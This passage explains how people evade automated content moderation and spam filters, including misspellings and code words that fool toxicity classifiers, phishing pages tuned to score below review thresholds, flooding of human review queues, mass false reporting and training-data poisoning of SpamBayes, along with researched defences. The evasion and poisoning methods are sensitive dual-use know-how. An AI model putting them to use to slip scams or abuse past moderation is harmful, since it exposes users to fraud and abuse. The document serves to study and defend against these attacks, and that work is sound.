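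Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States, while the amount of violating content had barely changed in most areas. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* describes the exceptions on Facebook, where violent content, bullying and harassment increased. A higher threshold would be expected to reduce mistakes and let through more violating content, but Meta also relaxed some of its speech rules at the same time, so the figures can't isolate the threshold's effect.

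The number of mistakes also falls when a platform removes less, even if each removal is as likely to be wrong as before. Precision, the share of enforcement actions that were correct, avoids this problem. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one action in eleven on Facebook was a mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. The two figures are compatible, because Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says the company removed less than 1% of posts, and 9% of 1% is 0.09%.

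Meta's reported threshold for banning advertisers is much higher. In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported from internal documents that the company banned an advertiser only if its systems predicted fraud with at least 95% certainty (the article is on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). Suspected fraudsters below that threshold could keep advertising but had to pay more to win an ad auction. Meta told Reuters that these "penalty bids" had reduced scam reports and slightly reduced its revenue.

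The documents also describe limits on enforcement. Meta blocked small advertisers only after they had been flagged at least eight times for promoting financial fraud, and some big spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts. In the first half of 2025, the team vetting advertisers could not take measures that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Meta said that the 0.15% figure was not a hard limit and that the documents gave a selective view of its work.

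Under the cost rule, each threshold suits only one ratio between the costs of the two mistakes. The table lists that ratio and the share of items just above the threshold that would be harmless, assuming calibrated scores.

| Threshold | Reported use at Meta | Cost of a false positive, if a false negative costs 1 | Harmless share just above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | hiding comments, Palestinian territories, October 2023 | 0.33 | 75% |
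| 40% | hiding comments, wider region, October 2023 | 0.67 | 60% |
| 80% | hiding comments, normal setting | 4 | 20% |
| 95% | banning an advertiser for fraud | 19 | 5% |

Banning an advertiser does more damage than hiding a comment, which justifies some of the difference between the top and bottom rows. But Meta also loses far more revenue from a ban than from a hidden comment. A ratio of 19 to 1 seems hard to justify to the people the ads defraud.

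Some scam ads can evade moderation whatever score a classifier gives them, because they fit gaps in the written rules. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, Meta's staff found that only 23% broke the company's policies. The rest, such as ads for fake concert tickets, broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter".

### Lowering the score while readers still understand

Users can alter the spelling of a suspicious word, replace it with a coded one, or surround it with innocent words. The innocent words offset the evidence from the rest of the message, as they do in spam.

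Users can evade some classifiers by misspelling words in ways that people still understand. A reader recognises "idiiot", but the misspelling may not have been in the training data of a classifier that treats each word as a single unit, so what the classifier learned about "idiot" doesn't apply. A classifier that uses short runs of letters does better, because a misspelled word can keep some of the original runs. The three-letter runs in "idiot" are "idi", "dio" and "iot", and "idiiot" still contains the first and last of these.

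Users can evade a classifier without misspelling words by using a code that readers understand but the classifier has not learned. For example, they write "unalive" for "kill" or use a watermelon emoji for the Palestinian flag. As a code spreads, more readers understand it, but the platform also gets more examples to learn from. TikTok uses keyword lists to search for variants, and its staff add new words as they find them. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company's newer systems can follow changing code words, slang and emoji meanings.

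*Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks* (Huertas-García, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2023) found that altered spelling could also get around TikTok's search controls. Searching for "self-harm" led to a page offering support, while a disguised spelling led to videos. The researchers generated disguised words in five languages and trained a model to detect them. It scored 0.88 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector. Because a program generated the disguises, the score is weaker evidence of how well the model would detect codes that people invent later.

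### Tests on toxicity classifiers

The first well-known test came soon after Google and its sister company Jigsaw launched Perspective, a service that scores how likely a comment is to drive people out of a discussion. Anyone could type a sentence into its website and see the score. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (February 2017), Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues took nine toxic example sentences from the site and misspelled the insults or put dots or spaces between their letters. The original sentences scored 79% to 91%, and the altered ones 2% to 20%.

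Not every misspelling worked. Perspective gave most random or misspelled words a toxicity score of about 34%, and it was fairly robust to random changes to insults. The researchers had to try different changes, but one that worked in one sentence usually worked in others. An attacker could therefore build a dictionary of altered spellings and reuse it, much as a spammer reuses a list of good words.

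Perspective also wrongly gave high scores to sentences that denied an insult. Adding "not" to the same nine sentences lowered their scores only to between 65% and 84%. The insulting word affected the score more than the sentence's meaning did.

*All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018) reports a much broader test than one on nine hand-picked sentences, which can prove that a weakness exists but not how common it is. The researchers rebuilt seven hate-speech classifiers from earlier research and tried six automatic attacks: two that altered spelling, two that moved word boundaries and two that added innocent words. Every classifier was vulnerable to some degree. A combination of two attacks completely defeated the classifiers that read whole words, badly weakened those that read characters, and significantly reduced Perspective's accuracy. Training on examples of the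 attacks helped but didn't fully solve the problem.

The classifiers also performed poorly when nobody was trying to fool them. A logistic regression model trained on Wikipedia comments had an F1 of 0.86 on other Wikipedia comments, but between 0.24 and 0.50 on three sets of tweets, because abusive tweets used different words from the abusive Wikipedia comments it had learned from.

One hate-speech classifier correctly passed 89% of tweets that were offensive but not hateful, while four others passed between 23% and 40%. It scored higher because it didn't recognise over 40% of the words in an average tweet and had learned to associate unknown words with harmless text. A classifier like this would be especially easy to evade, because misspelling an insult replaces a word that strongly indicates hate with one that weakly indicates harmless text.

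Gröndahl and colleagues also showed that inserting a common swear word in the middle of "I love you" raised its Perspective toxicity score from 0.02 to 0.77. The score was never meant to measure hate speech alone, so this isn't necessarily an error by Perspective's own definition, but it is one if a website uses the score to enforce a rule against hate.

Later work shows some progress. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) reports that Perspective correctly classified nine toxic sentences from Hosseini's set, while two other models missed several. Negation, the paper's main subject, still caused errors. One of the paper's proposed corrections queries Perspective repeatedly to estimate how much weight it gives each phrase, so defenders can use the same kind of probing as attackers.

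Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) tested Perspective more broadly in *Critical Perspectives*, using a new set of difficult sentences they wrote. Even after a major update, Perspective had serious shortcomings in several categories of toxicity. *All You Need is "Leet"* (2025) finds the most toxic word in a tweet by deleting words one at a time and checking how the score changes. This takes one probe per word, while Lowd and Meek's spammer needed thousands of probes. Part of the reason is that Perspective returns a score, whereas a spam filter usually reveals only whether a message passed.

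Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) found in *EvoHarmBench* that even leading language models used as moderators missed most harmful posts that had been reworded in ways people could still understand.

### What users learn from a penalty

On most platforms users see only the penalty, and often can't easily tell what caused it. After TikTok began automatic removals in the United States in July 2021, a creator named Rebecca told Communications Daily about two of her removed videos, each of which included a clip by another user (*TikTok Sees Wave of Takedown Disputes After Automation Shift*, 2021). TikTok removed one for nudity, though Rebecca was fully clothed and the original clip stayed up. It removed the other because the person in the clip was a minor, but left the minor's own video online. She had dozens of similar cases and couldn't find a pattern. TikTok restored most of the videos on appeal.

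Axios' *TikTok introducing more automation to video removals* (2021) reports that TikTok had put the false positive rate of its automatic removals at 5%. A creator who treats each of these errors as a clue will draw false conclusions. If someone says "gun" in ten videos and TikTok removes one, the cause may be the word, an image, the music or a random error. To find out, the creator would have to upload matched videos with and without the word, several times each, and risk strikes on the account. Dropping the word is easier, so creators may well avoid many words that never triggered a removal.

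Deleting people's comments changes what they post. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied 412 million Facebook comments from the summer of 2022. They compared comments that a classifier scored just above a penalty threshold with those just below it, which should be alike except for the penalty. In the week after a user's first deletion, Facebook hid or deleted about half as many of their comments as it otherwise would have. After four weeks, the user was commenting about as much as before but still had fewer comments hidden or deleted. Hiding a comment had no significant effect.

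The researchers conclude that deletion deterred people from breaking the rules but not from commenting. However, they counted only violations that Facebook acted on, so someone who had learned to phrase threats so that the classifier missed them would look the same in the data as someone who had stopped making threats.

The study's results for whole threads are harder to explain as evasion. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deleting one comment led to fewer violations by other participants. These people received no warning and saw no sign that a comment had been deleted, so the deletion couldn't have taught them what to avoid. More likely, they had one less provocation to answer. Some of the change in the warned users may also be genuine, but we can't tell how much from the study.

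A platform can also show people how the classifier scores a comment before they post it. Hosseini and colleagues noted in 2017 that Perspective returns scores quickly enough for a website to display them while a commenter is still typing. Someone who sees a high score can calm down and rephrase, or can keep adjusting the insult until the score drops. A check before posting removes the extra penalty for a flagged probe in the formula from Debenedetti and colleagues, because users don't get strikes for drafts.

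Whether advance warnings are worthwhile depends on how many violations are accidental. Meta lets users erase a first, less serious strike by completing a short course. Nearly half of those who answered a question about it said they hadn't known the rule they broke, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). These people had an obvious reason to plead ignorance, and repeat offenders weren't eligible. Still, if even a quarter of first offenders really didn't know the rule, an advance warning would prevent many violations. People who post scams and threats generally know what they are doing, so a warning would mostly help them get past the filter.

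### Coded words that break no rule

Suppose a man makes a video about surviving a suicide attempt, to encourage others to get help. He says "unalive" throughout because he has heard that TikTok restricts videos containing the word "suicide". If the video already followed the rules, he gamed the score to avoid a false positive, as the museum editor did by rewording a newsletter.

The case is less clear if he wants to reach the For You feed, because TikTok applies stricter standards there than for leaving a video online. Topics that may make a video ineligible include youth well-being, body image, sexually suggestive content and elections. A sex-education video can comply with every rule on removal and still fall under one of these headings. If a careful review would have kept the video out of the feed, the coded word lets him evade a real rule, though one with a mild penalty.

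Disguised words can do harm even when the person using them means well, though Huertas-García and colleagues treat them mainly as a tool of malicious users. A vulnerable person who searches for a coded term may miss the support page that the ordinary word brings up. TikTok lets live-stream hosts block keywords and their variations, but a newly invented word for suicide can still reach a host who has chosen not to hear about it. Once supportive users have made a code familiar, people who encourage self-harm can use it too.

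People who defend coded words can point to how often platforms make mistakes. Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years* reports that platforms overturned 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that EU users contested over two years. That is almost 50 million reversals, not counting errors that nobody contested. The 30% rate can't be applied to all moderation decisions, because people are more likely to contest the bad ones.

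These errors affect some groups more than others. Early versions of Perspective gave high toxicity scores to harmless comments that mentioned a race, religion or gender. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) explains that most comments with such words in the training data were toxic, so the classifier learned to treat the words as evidence of toxicity. People describing their own lives had to avoid naming their group or accept a higher score.

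During the war in Gaza, The Intercept reviewed hidden Instagram comments that contained only emojis, including one with just three Palestinian flags. Meta said it hid the flag only in contexts that broke its rules and had no policy aimed at the flag itself. Human Rights Watch identified six kinds of unjustified restriction on posts about Palestine, such as removals and account suspensions, and found at least 100 cases of each. It collected these cases from people who had complained, so we can't calculate an error rate from them, but there are too many to dismiss as isolated mistakes.

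Much of the disagreement depends on whether users have a better way to correct an error. An appeal to a person fixes the mistake and may give the platform a corrected example to learn from, whereas a coded word fixes it only for that post and teaches the platform nothing about the original error. If appeals work, users who skip them burden everyone else for their own convenience. When a classifier also decides the appeal, as in the Al-Shifa case, rewording may be the only remedy. Rewording is also faster, which matters for news that will be old by the time an appeal succeeds.

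Better classifiers could reduce users' need for code words, but only if they recognize more than vocabulary. A classifier that has only learned that "unalive" means "kill" will treat the survivor's video exactly as if he had said "kill." It also has to distinguish a video that discourages suicide from one that encourages it.

Meta raised its thresholds in 2025, which may make it possible to test why people use coded words. If they mainly want to avoid false positives, their use of codes should have fallen on Facebook after the change, relative to platforms that didn't raise their thresholds. The result would be less clear if people kept using codes out of habit or posted the same video on several platforms.

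Under political censorship, users may be evading a filter that works as intended. *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022) describes how activists in China get past keyword filters on the social network Weibo by replacing banned words with others that sound the same. The censor would count these posts as true positives, so the activists can't defend themselves by pointing to errors, only by arguing that the rule is unjust. A more accurate classifier would make such codes more necessary. The watermelon has a similar history. Mona Shtaya, a researcher who follows Meta's speech policies, told The Intercept that Palestinian artists adopted it decades ago, when Israeli authorities denied them the right to display their flag.

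## Attacks on the review band

Many of the gates described so far send unclear items to a person, and operators often count on this review to catch what the filter misses. This assumes that bad items the filter fails to recognise get middling scores and so fall in the review band, that reviewers judge those items more accurately than the filter does, and that there are enough reviewers to look at everything in the band before it does any harm. If all three assumptions hold, the filter decides only the easy cases.

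The premises are reasonable for ordinary errors, but an attacker can undermine any of them. Attackers can make a bad item score so low that no reviewer sees it, exploit reviewers' mistakes and delays, or fill the band with other items until the reviewers fall behind. The cost rule for review doesn't account for a full queue, because it assumes a reviewer is always available at the same price.

### Bad items that never reach a reviewer

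A filter's uncertainty depends on the same features as its classification, so a score of 0.05 may mean that a web page is harmless or that someone has removed everything the filter would have recognised.

In a 2021 contest, teams had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same in a browser but scored below 0.1 on seven detectors. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports that four teams succeeded with every page on every detector. A gate whose review band started at 0.30 would have passed all these pages without review. The detectors returned exact probabilities and accepted unlimited submissions, so the contestants had an easier task than most real attackers. Even so, one person working alone finished in 12 days with 608 queries.

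Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a commercial detector that checks images of web pages for phishing. In July 2022 it sent analysts 9,174 pages, associated with the 40 most commonly targeted domains, that it could not classify confidently. The researchers looked through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might have been designed to evade the detector. The others were just unlike its training data, for example because a site used a new logo.

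About 2% of the pages examined looked like deliberate evasion, and the tactics were simple. Of the 100 pages, 25 changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred its logo and 20 used cropping, with some pages combining several tactics. But a page whose disguise worked completely would have scored too low to enter the analysts' queue, so the sample shows what partly successful evasion looks like but can't be used to estimate how often evasion succeeds.

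Checking more than the content makes complete evasion harder. Facebook's content classifier is the last of four layers against spam, after checks for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual behaviour. A spammer who rewrites a post until its text looks harmless may still be caught because the account is fake. Spammers usually can't tell which layer caught them.

### Reviewers who are wrong or late

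*Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild* (Sculley, Otey and colleagues, 2011) describes how Google combined models and people to review advertisements. Many models scored each ad, and the system automatically allowed or blocked it if their combined prediction was confident. Otherwise, the ad might go to a human expert. Google used specially trained reviewers because the crowdsourced labels it had tried weren't good enough. More senior experts regularly re-rated a sample of each reviewer's decisions, and an independent group of experts checked those results.

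Even a fairly accurate reviewer can be a weak defence against someone who keeps trying. Suppose a reviewer mistakenly approves one bad ad in ten, and each decision is independent. A scammer who submits seven versions has a 52% chance of getting at least one approved. In practice the decisions won't be independent, because a reviewer who recognises the first version as a scam will probably recognise the second. A platform can make this more likely by showing reviewers an advertiser's earlier submissions.

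Human reviewers do make some attacks harder. Sculley and colleagues argue that human review makes reverse-engineering the filter, as Lowd and Meek described, less useful. They don't report testing this, but it is plausible because a spam filter returns the same verdict every time within seconds, while a reviewer may take hours and a second reviewer may disagree with the first.

The delay before review also harms users if the item stays online while it waits. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, studied a security company's phishing detector that blocks pages when its confidence is high and sends those in the middle range to analysts. The company let people visit the middle-range pages in the meantime, to avoid blocking legitimate sites. The analysts' decisions helped improve the detector, but came too late to protect the first visitors.

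To find out whether those visitors would have noticed anything wrong, the researchers showed 126 people screenshots of 18 such phishing pages and two legitimate ones, without mentioning phishing. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that each page belonged to a popular brand. The phishing pages averaged about 4, and the first five, which included some of the most convincing, averaged about 4.5. IT experts were more sceptical overall, but not at the start of the survey. These results probably overstate the danger, because someone could agree that a page looks like PayPal's and still hesitate to type in a password. The participants also saw no context, such as a suspicious message leading to the page.

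Ads on Google can also start running before their review is complete. According to Search Engine Land's *Google Ads*, an ad that passes a first automated check starts to appear on Google for users who have safe search turned off. A second automated check follows, and a trained person makes the final decision if the system can't.

As in the Al-Shifa case, an appeal doesn't always reach a person. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta's AI deleted Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that users could often appeal only through more AI. A second model is useful as a reviewer only if it corrects some of the first model's mistakes. If both were trained on similar examples, they may make the same mistakes.

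### Filling the queue

Suppose a platform receives 10 million posts a day and 1% of them, or 100,000, fall in the review band. Its reviewers can handle 120,000 a day. An attacker then adds 50,000 borderline posts a day, which increases traffic by only 0.5%. The reviewers now receive 150,000 posts a day, so a backlog grows by 30,000 a day.

During the attack, the backlog grows by 30,000 posts a day. That is a quarter of what the reviewers can do in a day, so each day adds six hours to the wait. After a week, 210,000 posts are waiting, and a new one will wait 42 hours if the reviewers take posts in order of arrival. When the attack stops, the reviewers can reduce the backlog by only 20,000 posts a day, so they need ten and a half days to catch up.

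The extra posts needn't break any rule; they could, for example, quote threats in order to condemn them. If the reviewers approve the posts, the accounts get no strikes, so the attacker avoids the penalty for flagged items in Debenedetti and colleagues' formula.

The platform can stop the backlog from growing by narrowing the band until it contains 30,000 fewer posts a day. Suppose the band runs from 0.30 to 0.97 and the costs are the same as in the earlier example: 9 for a false positive, 1 for a false negative and 0.3 for a review. The table compares two ways of narrowing the band, assuming the scores are still calibrated.

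| Treatment of 30,000 posts a day | Their average score | New mistakes a day | Cost of the mistakes | Cost of reviewing the posts instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the lowest-scoring posts | 0.35 | 10,500 bad posts published | 10,500 | 9,000 |
| Block the highest-scoring posts | 0.93 | 2,100 good posts blocked | 18,900 | 9,000 |

An attacker can exploit a platform's choice to pass the lowest-scoring posts, even if passing them costs only slightly more than reviewing them. If the band now starts at 0.40, a scammer can word 20,000 scam posts so that they score 0.35, and the platform publishes them all without review.

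*Two Can Play That Game* (Shah, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) simulated a flooding attack on a security team. The simulated team was modelled on one that inspects alerts about possible intrusions for the US Army Research Laboratory. About 1,919 alerts arrived each hour, and the team could inspect 1,920. It could also call in extra analysts for up to 28,800 more inspections over two weeks. One program learned when to call in the extra analysts, and another learned when to send false alerts. The attacking program could see the backlog and how many extra inspections were left.

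When the attacker could send no more false alerts than the team had extra inspections, the average time to deal with an alert never exceeded two hours in 500 simulations with a daily limit on false alerts. Without the daily limit, it never exceeded three hours. When the attacker could send 10% more than that number of false alerts, the average exceeded four hours, which the team considered unacceptable, in 22% of the hours simulated. The attacker's false alerts still equalled less than 5% of normal traffic.

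The attacker could also cause long delays without sending more alerts. The team could call in extra analysts only in blocks of 60 inspections, and the defending program had been trained on false alerts that came in blocks of the same size. When the attacker sent 30 at a time, the program used up this reserve too quickly, and delays exceeded four hours in 12% of hours. After the researchers retrained it on examples of this attack, it let the queue grow slightly longer before calling in extra analysts, and kept delays under two hours 95% of the time.

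These results suggest that an operator should compare its spare review capacity with the number of borderline items an attacker could send. In the example with 10 million posts, the attacker sends 50,000 a day and reviewers have spare capacity for only 20,000, so no reviewer schedule could keep up. The platform could instead reduce the number of posts. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, Facebook may set a lower activity limit for an account that seems suspicious but not enough to block. This slows flooding without needing reviewers.

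### Choosing which items to inspect

If reviewers can't inspect everything, the operator has to decide what they inspect first. In a talk reported by @Scale, Daniel Greenia described a "gray zone" of accounts on Google's AdWords that the classifier couldn't confidently classify as fraudulent or legitimate. There were more of these than the analysts could review, so Google ranked the accounts by how much money was at stake. This directs effort to the largest losses, but a fraudster who knows about the ranking can use many small accounts to stay near the bottom.

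When analysts can't inspect every alert, any fixed order of review lets fraudsters use the kinds of fraud that analysts never reach. Suppose two kinds of fraud each trigger 100 alerts a day, including false alarms, and analysts can inspect 100 in total. If they always inspect the first kind, a fraudster can use the second and never get caught. If they choose 100 of the 200 at random, each alert has a 50% chance of being inspected, even if the fraudster knows the policy.

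*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) develops this idea more precisely. It models a contest in which the attacker can see every outstanding alert and knows the defender's policy, but not which alerts the defender will inspect next. The defender's program learns how often to inspect each type of alert, given what is in the queue. If an attack triggers several types of alert and one of them is currently rare, the defender can find the attack with few inspections by checking alerts of that type.

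One test of the policy used simulated alerts from Suricata, an open-source intrusion detector. In one setting, the defender could inspect 1,000 alerts every half hour, while ordinary traffic produced about 92,000 false ones. Following Suricata's built-in priorities led to larger losses than dividing inspections equally among alert types. The learned policy did 50% better than equal division. In a second test, on card fraud, it typically did at least 25% better than the alternatives. Misjudging the attacker's resources worsened its results by less than 10%.

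Inspection may also deter attacks that it would have been unlikely to catch. In the model from *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018), people who might misuse sensitive records weigh the gain against the chance and consequences of getting caught, and some decide not to try. Deterrence works better on employees who could lose their jobs than on spammers with thousands of disposable accounts.

### False reports

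On platforms that accept user reports, an attacker can also send other people's posts for review. Meta (2021) uses the term *mass reporting* for coordinated reporting meant to get an account or post wrongly removed. The company took down a network in Vietnam that had falsely reported activists and other critics of the government. Members filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against a target. Some also created fake accounts in the target's name, then reported the real account as the fake one. JURIST's *Meta announces removal of three state-linked fake account networks* (2023) describes an operation in Bolivia, linked to the government and the MAS party, that combined fake accounts with mass reports against opposition figures.

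Repeated reports give reviewers more chances to make a mistake. If reviewers considered each report separately and wrongly upheld 1% of the false ones, 100 false reports about a post would have a 63% chance of getting it removed. The platform can reduce this risk and save reviewers' time by combining all reports about a post into one review, though this wouldn't help if the attacker reported 100 different posts by the same person.

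*Collective Obfuscation and Crowdsourcing* (2022) distinguishes reports meant to harm a person from "poison reports", which are meant to harm the platform. If the platform accepts enough poison reports as true, it gets worse at telling true reports from false ones. Poison reports do the most damage when they are numerous and varied, or when acting on a false report has serious consequences.

Some penalties depend on a count of complaints. *Instagram creators hit by new fake copyright strike scam* (The News International, 2026) reports that in September 2026 scammers were filing false copyright complaints against Instagram creators to exploit an automated system that penalises repeated strikes. One creator with more than 1.5 million followers paid $50 to get his account back. Bradbury's *Copyright scammers get Instagram accounts suspended and demand payment* (2026) also reports that the scammers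 demanded money to withdraw their complaints. The strike count works like a score that a stranger can raise without the creator doing anything.

Most reports may nevertheless be honest. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) examined Yahoo Answers, where human inspectors checked reports within three days and usually within one. Users who filed more reports also had more reports upheld, and the study concludes that users in general did not abuse the system, even though there was no penalty for a false report. This correlation is limited evidence of honesty, because it would also be high if a third of every user's reports were wrong. A low overall rate of false reports also does little to protect an activist whom hundreds of people target.

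### Pushing legitimate mail into the band

An attacker who can influence a filter's training can fill the review band with items that other people sent. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues demonstrated this on SpamBayes in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). By default, the filter accepts messages that score up to 0.15 as legitimate, labels those from 0.15 to 0.9 "unsure" and treats higher scores as spam. The recipient has to review the unsure messages, in the inbox or a separate folder, so the filter would save no time if every message were unsure.

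SpamBayes gives each word a score before combining the words into a score for the message. Leaving out an adjustment for rare words, the word's score is

*score of word* = *share of spam containing it* / (*share of spam containing it* + *share of legitimate mail containing it*)

In a *dictionary attack*, the attacker sends emails that each contain tens of thousands of ordinary words. The recipient correctly labels them as spam, and when the filter retrains, all those words look more like spam.

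Suppose the training mail consists of 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones. "Meeting" occurs in 20 of the spam messages and 400 of the legitimate ones, so its score is 0.05. "Trombone" occurs in two legitimate messages, from the recipient's orchestra, and in no spam, so its score is 0. The attacker then adds 101 spam emails, about 1% of the total, that contain both words. The score for "meeting" rises to 0.23, and the score for "trombone" rises to 0.98. An attacker who sends the whole dictionary will include rare words like "trombone" without having to guess them. Paul Graham had expected such words to protect a personal filter because outsiders wouldn't know which ones to use.

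In one experiment, attack emails built from the 90,000 most common words in Usenet posts made up 1% of SpamBayes's training messages and caused it to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The attack was larger than the 1% figure suggests, because those emails together contained roughly three times as many words as all the genuine mail. An operator could notice such large messages, but an attacker could split the word list among many smaller ones.

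Nelson and colleagues also tried a *focused attack*, which blocks one expected email. For example, a company bidding for a contract could send the customer spam containing the names of a competitor's products and employees, so that the filter hides the competitor's bid. With 300 attack emails, the attack changed the classification of 60% of targets even when the attacker correctly guessed only 30% of the words in the target message. The test used only 20 target messages, so the percentage is approximate.

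The researchers then tried moving the thresholds. The attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so new thresholds might still separate the two. They trained the filter on half of the mail, scored the other half and used the results to choose both thresholds. SpamBayes then classified no legitimate mail as spam and only a moderate amount as unsure. But it also classified almost all the spam as unsure, even when attack emails made up only 1% of the training messages.

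This defence protects legitimate mail by giving reviewers much more work. Half of the mail in the experiment was spam, so the spam alone would send nearly half of all messages to review. If the platform with 10 million posts a day had to review half of them, it would need more than 40 times as many reviewers. Moving the thresholds can correct for a shift in the scores, but it can't restore a filter's lost ability to tell good items from bad ones.

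A second defence worked better against dictionary attacks. It trained small filters with and without each new training message, then compared how many other emails they classified correctly. This identified every dictionary attack email and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against focused attacks, because an email that makes the filter misclassify one future message may not reduce its accuracy on the test messages.

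### When decisions become training labels

Operators often train the filter on reviewers' decisions, so one mistake can affect many later items. Suppose a reviewer approves a scam ad because its fake discount looks genuine, and colleagues approve several hundred copies. After retraining, the filter gives the next 50,000 copies a score of 0.1. This puts them below the review band, so no reviewer sees them and can correct the mistake. Likewise, if reviewers wrongly remove posts in an unfamiliar dialect, the retrained filter may block similar posts without human review.

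The review band can also give attackers some influence over what the filter learns. Both commercial phishing detectors described above sent uncertain pages to analysts and trained on their labels. This is usually efficient, because labeling a difficult page improves the detector more than labeling another obvious one. But an attacker who can produce uncertain pages can choose many of the examples that analysts label.

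Adding common words to spam can make a filter block more legitimate mail, even when every training message is labelled correctly. Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, took spam from a public collection and added 100 common English words to the body of each message and two to its subject line. They then trained a naive Bayes filter on the correctly labelled messages. The filter caught all the spam, but the share of blocked messages that were actually spam fell from 85% to 67%. In a collection with 2,412 legitimate messages, that means it wrongly blocked about 235 of them instead of about 87.

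Spammers have little reason to do this deliberately, since it makes their own mail easier to catch. Stern and colleagues also point out that established filters have already learned from a lot of clean mail, so the attack would take a long time to make a measurable difference. But ordinary padding can have the same effect by accident, as when random dictionary words became weak evidence of spam in Lowd and Meek's filters.

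Google's ad reviewers faced this risk because the company used their ratings both to train its models and to evaluate them. If reviewers and models shared a mistake, the measured accuracy would not reveal it. As one safeguard, Google sent reviewers some ads from every range of scores, including ads that the models were confident about. Within each range, it favoured ads that many people had seen. Sculley and colleagues report that this combined sampling scheme made the reviewers' work 50% more effective than drawing a separate sample for each purpose.

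Suppose the 50,000 copies of the scam ad are among 5 million low-scoring ads, and reviewers check 100 of those 5 million at random each day. On average, one of the 100 will be a copy. That is enough to find the mistake within days, but only if the person checking the copy recognizes the scam that the original reviewers missed. Having more senior experts re-rate decisions, as Google does, therefore matters as much as the sampling.

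## Retraining, secrecy and random thresholds as defences

An operator can retrain its filter after discovering that a scam is getting through, but the scammer can then change the scam again. Researchers have tried to break this cycle by predicting the attacker's next change, keeping the filter secret and varying the threshold at random. Most of these defences work much better if the attacker loses something when an attempt is blocked.

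### Predicting the disguise

In the game that Dalvi and colleagues set out in 2004, a spammer gains 20 units of utility for each spam message that passes the filter and loses some for each change to it, for example 1 unit for each added word. The spammer finds the set of changes that brings the message below the threshold with the smallest loss, and sends the original if that loss would exceed the gain. Finding this set is a version of the knapsack problem, because each change loses some utility and lowers the score by a certain amount. No known method solves every case quickly, but rounding the word weights makes a near-exact answer easy to compute.

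The filter's best reply is to work out what spam will look like once the spammer has disguised it. A naive Bayes filter estimates how often spam naturally contains the words in a message. The *adversary-aware* filter instead adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would send in this form:

*P*(message | disguised spam) = the sum of *P*(original | spam), over every original that the spammer would turn into this message or leave as it is

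The message with "refinance", "lenders", "meeting" and "attached" passed because its odds of being spam were 8 to 1 and the threshold was 9 to 1. Suppose that, for every legitimate message like this, 8 spam messages naturally look the same and another 300 contain only "refinance" and "lenders". If the easiest way to disguise all 300 is to add "meeting" and "attached", a filter that accounts for this would put the odds at 308 to 1 and block the message.

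Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list. The table shows how much spam each filter missed when a false positive counted ten times as much as a false negative.

| What the spammer could do | Missed by naive Bayes | Missed by the adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not reported |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
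| Add words totalling up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words got every spam message past naive Bayes, but the adversary-aware filter did about as well under this attack as naive Bayes had done without it. It also blocked no legitimate messages in that test, while naive Bayes blocked two. Its design assumes that spammers disguise any message that is easy to disguise, so it treats an undisguised message that looks like spam as probably legitimate. Applied literally, this rule would let through spam that the sender had not bothered to disguise.

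Lowd and Meek objected that the spammer in this game knows everything about the original filter and responds perfectly, but doesn't know that the filter has changed. Even a small deviation from the perfect response can defeat the new filter. In the example, the two sales words have a total weight of 5, each good word subtracts 1, and the threshold is about 3.17. A spammer who adds as few good words as possible stops after two, so removing either one would put the message back over the threshold. If the spammer adds a third, the total falls to 2, and removing one word raises it only to 3. The filter is designed to catch spammers who add no more good words than they need, so it scores this message as naive Bayes would and passes it.

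### Where repeated moves end

Dalvi and colleagues also let the spammer and the filter keep responding to each other. The adversary-aware filter beat plain naive Bayes in every round, but when the spammer could only add words, the filter's results kept alternating between two levels. Once spammers had used a set of good words, the retrained filter no longer counted them as good. Spammers then dropped those words, and the next filter counted them as good again. Each new filter was trained only on the latest round of messages, which probably made this cycle worse.

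Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, looked for the point at which neither the attacker nor the defender gains by changing strategy. Their example is a detector that finds computers infected with spam-sending software by counting the emails each one sends. The spammer can avoid detection by sending fewer emails, but then makes less money. If the operator lowers the threshold to catch the spammer again, the detector starts to flag uninfected computers.

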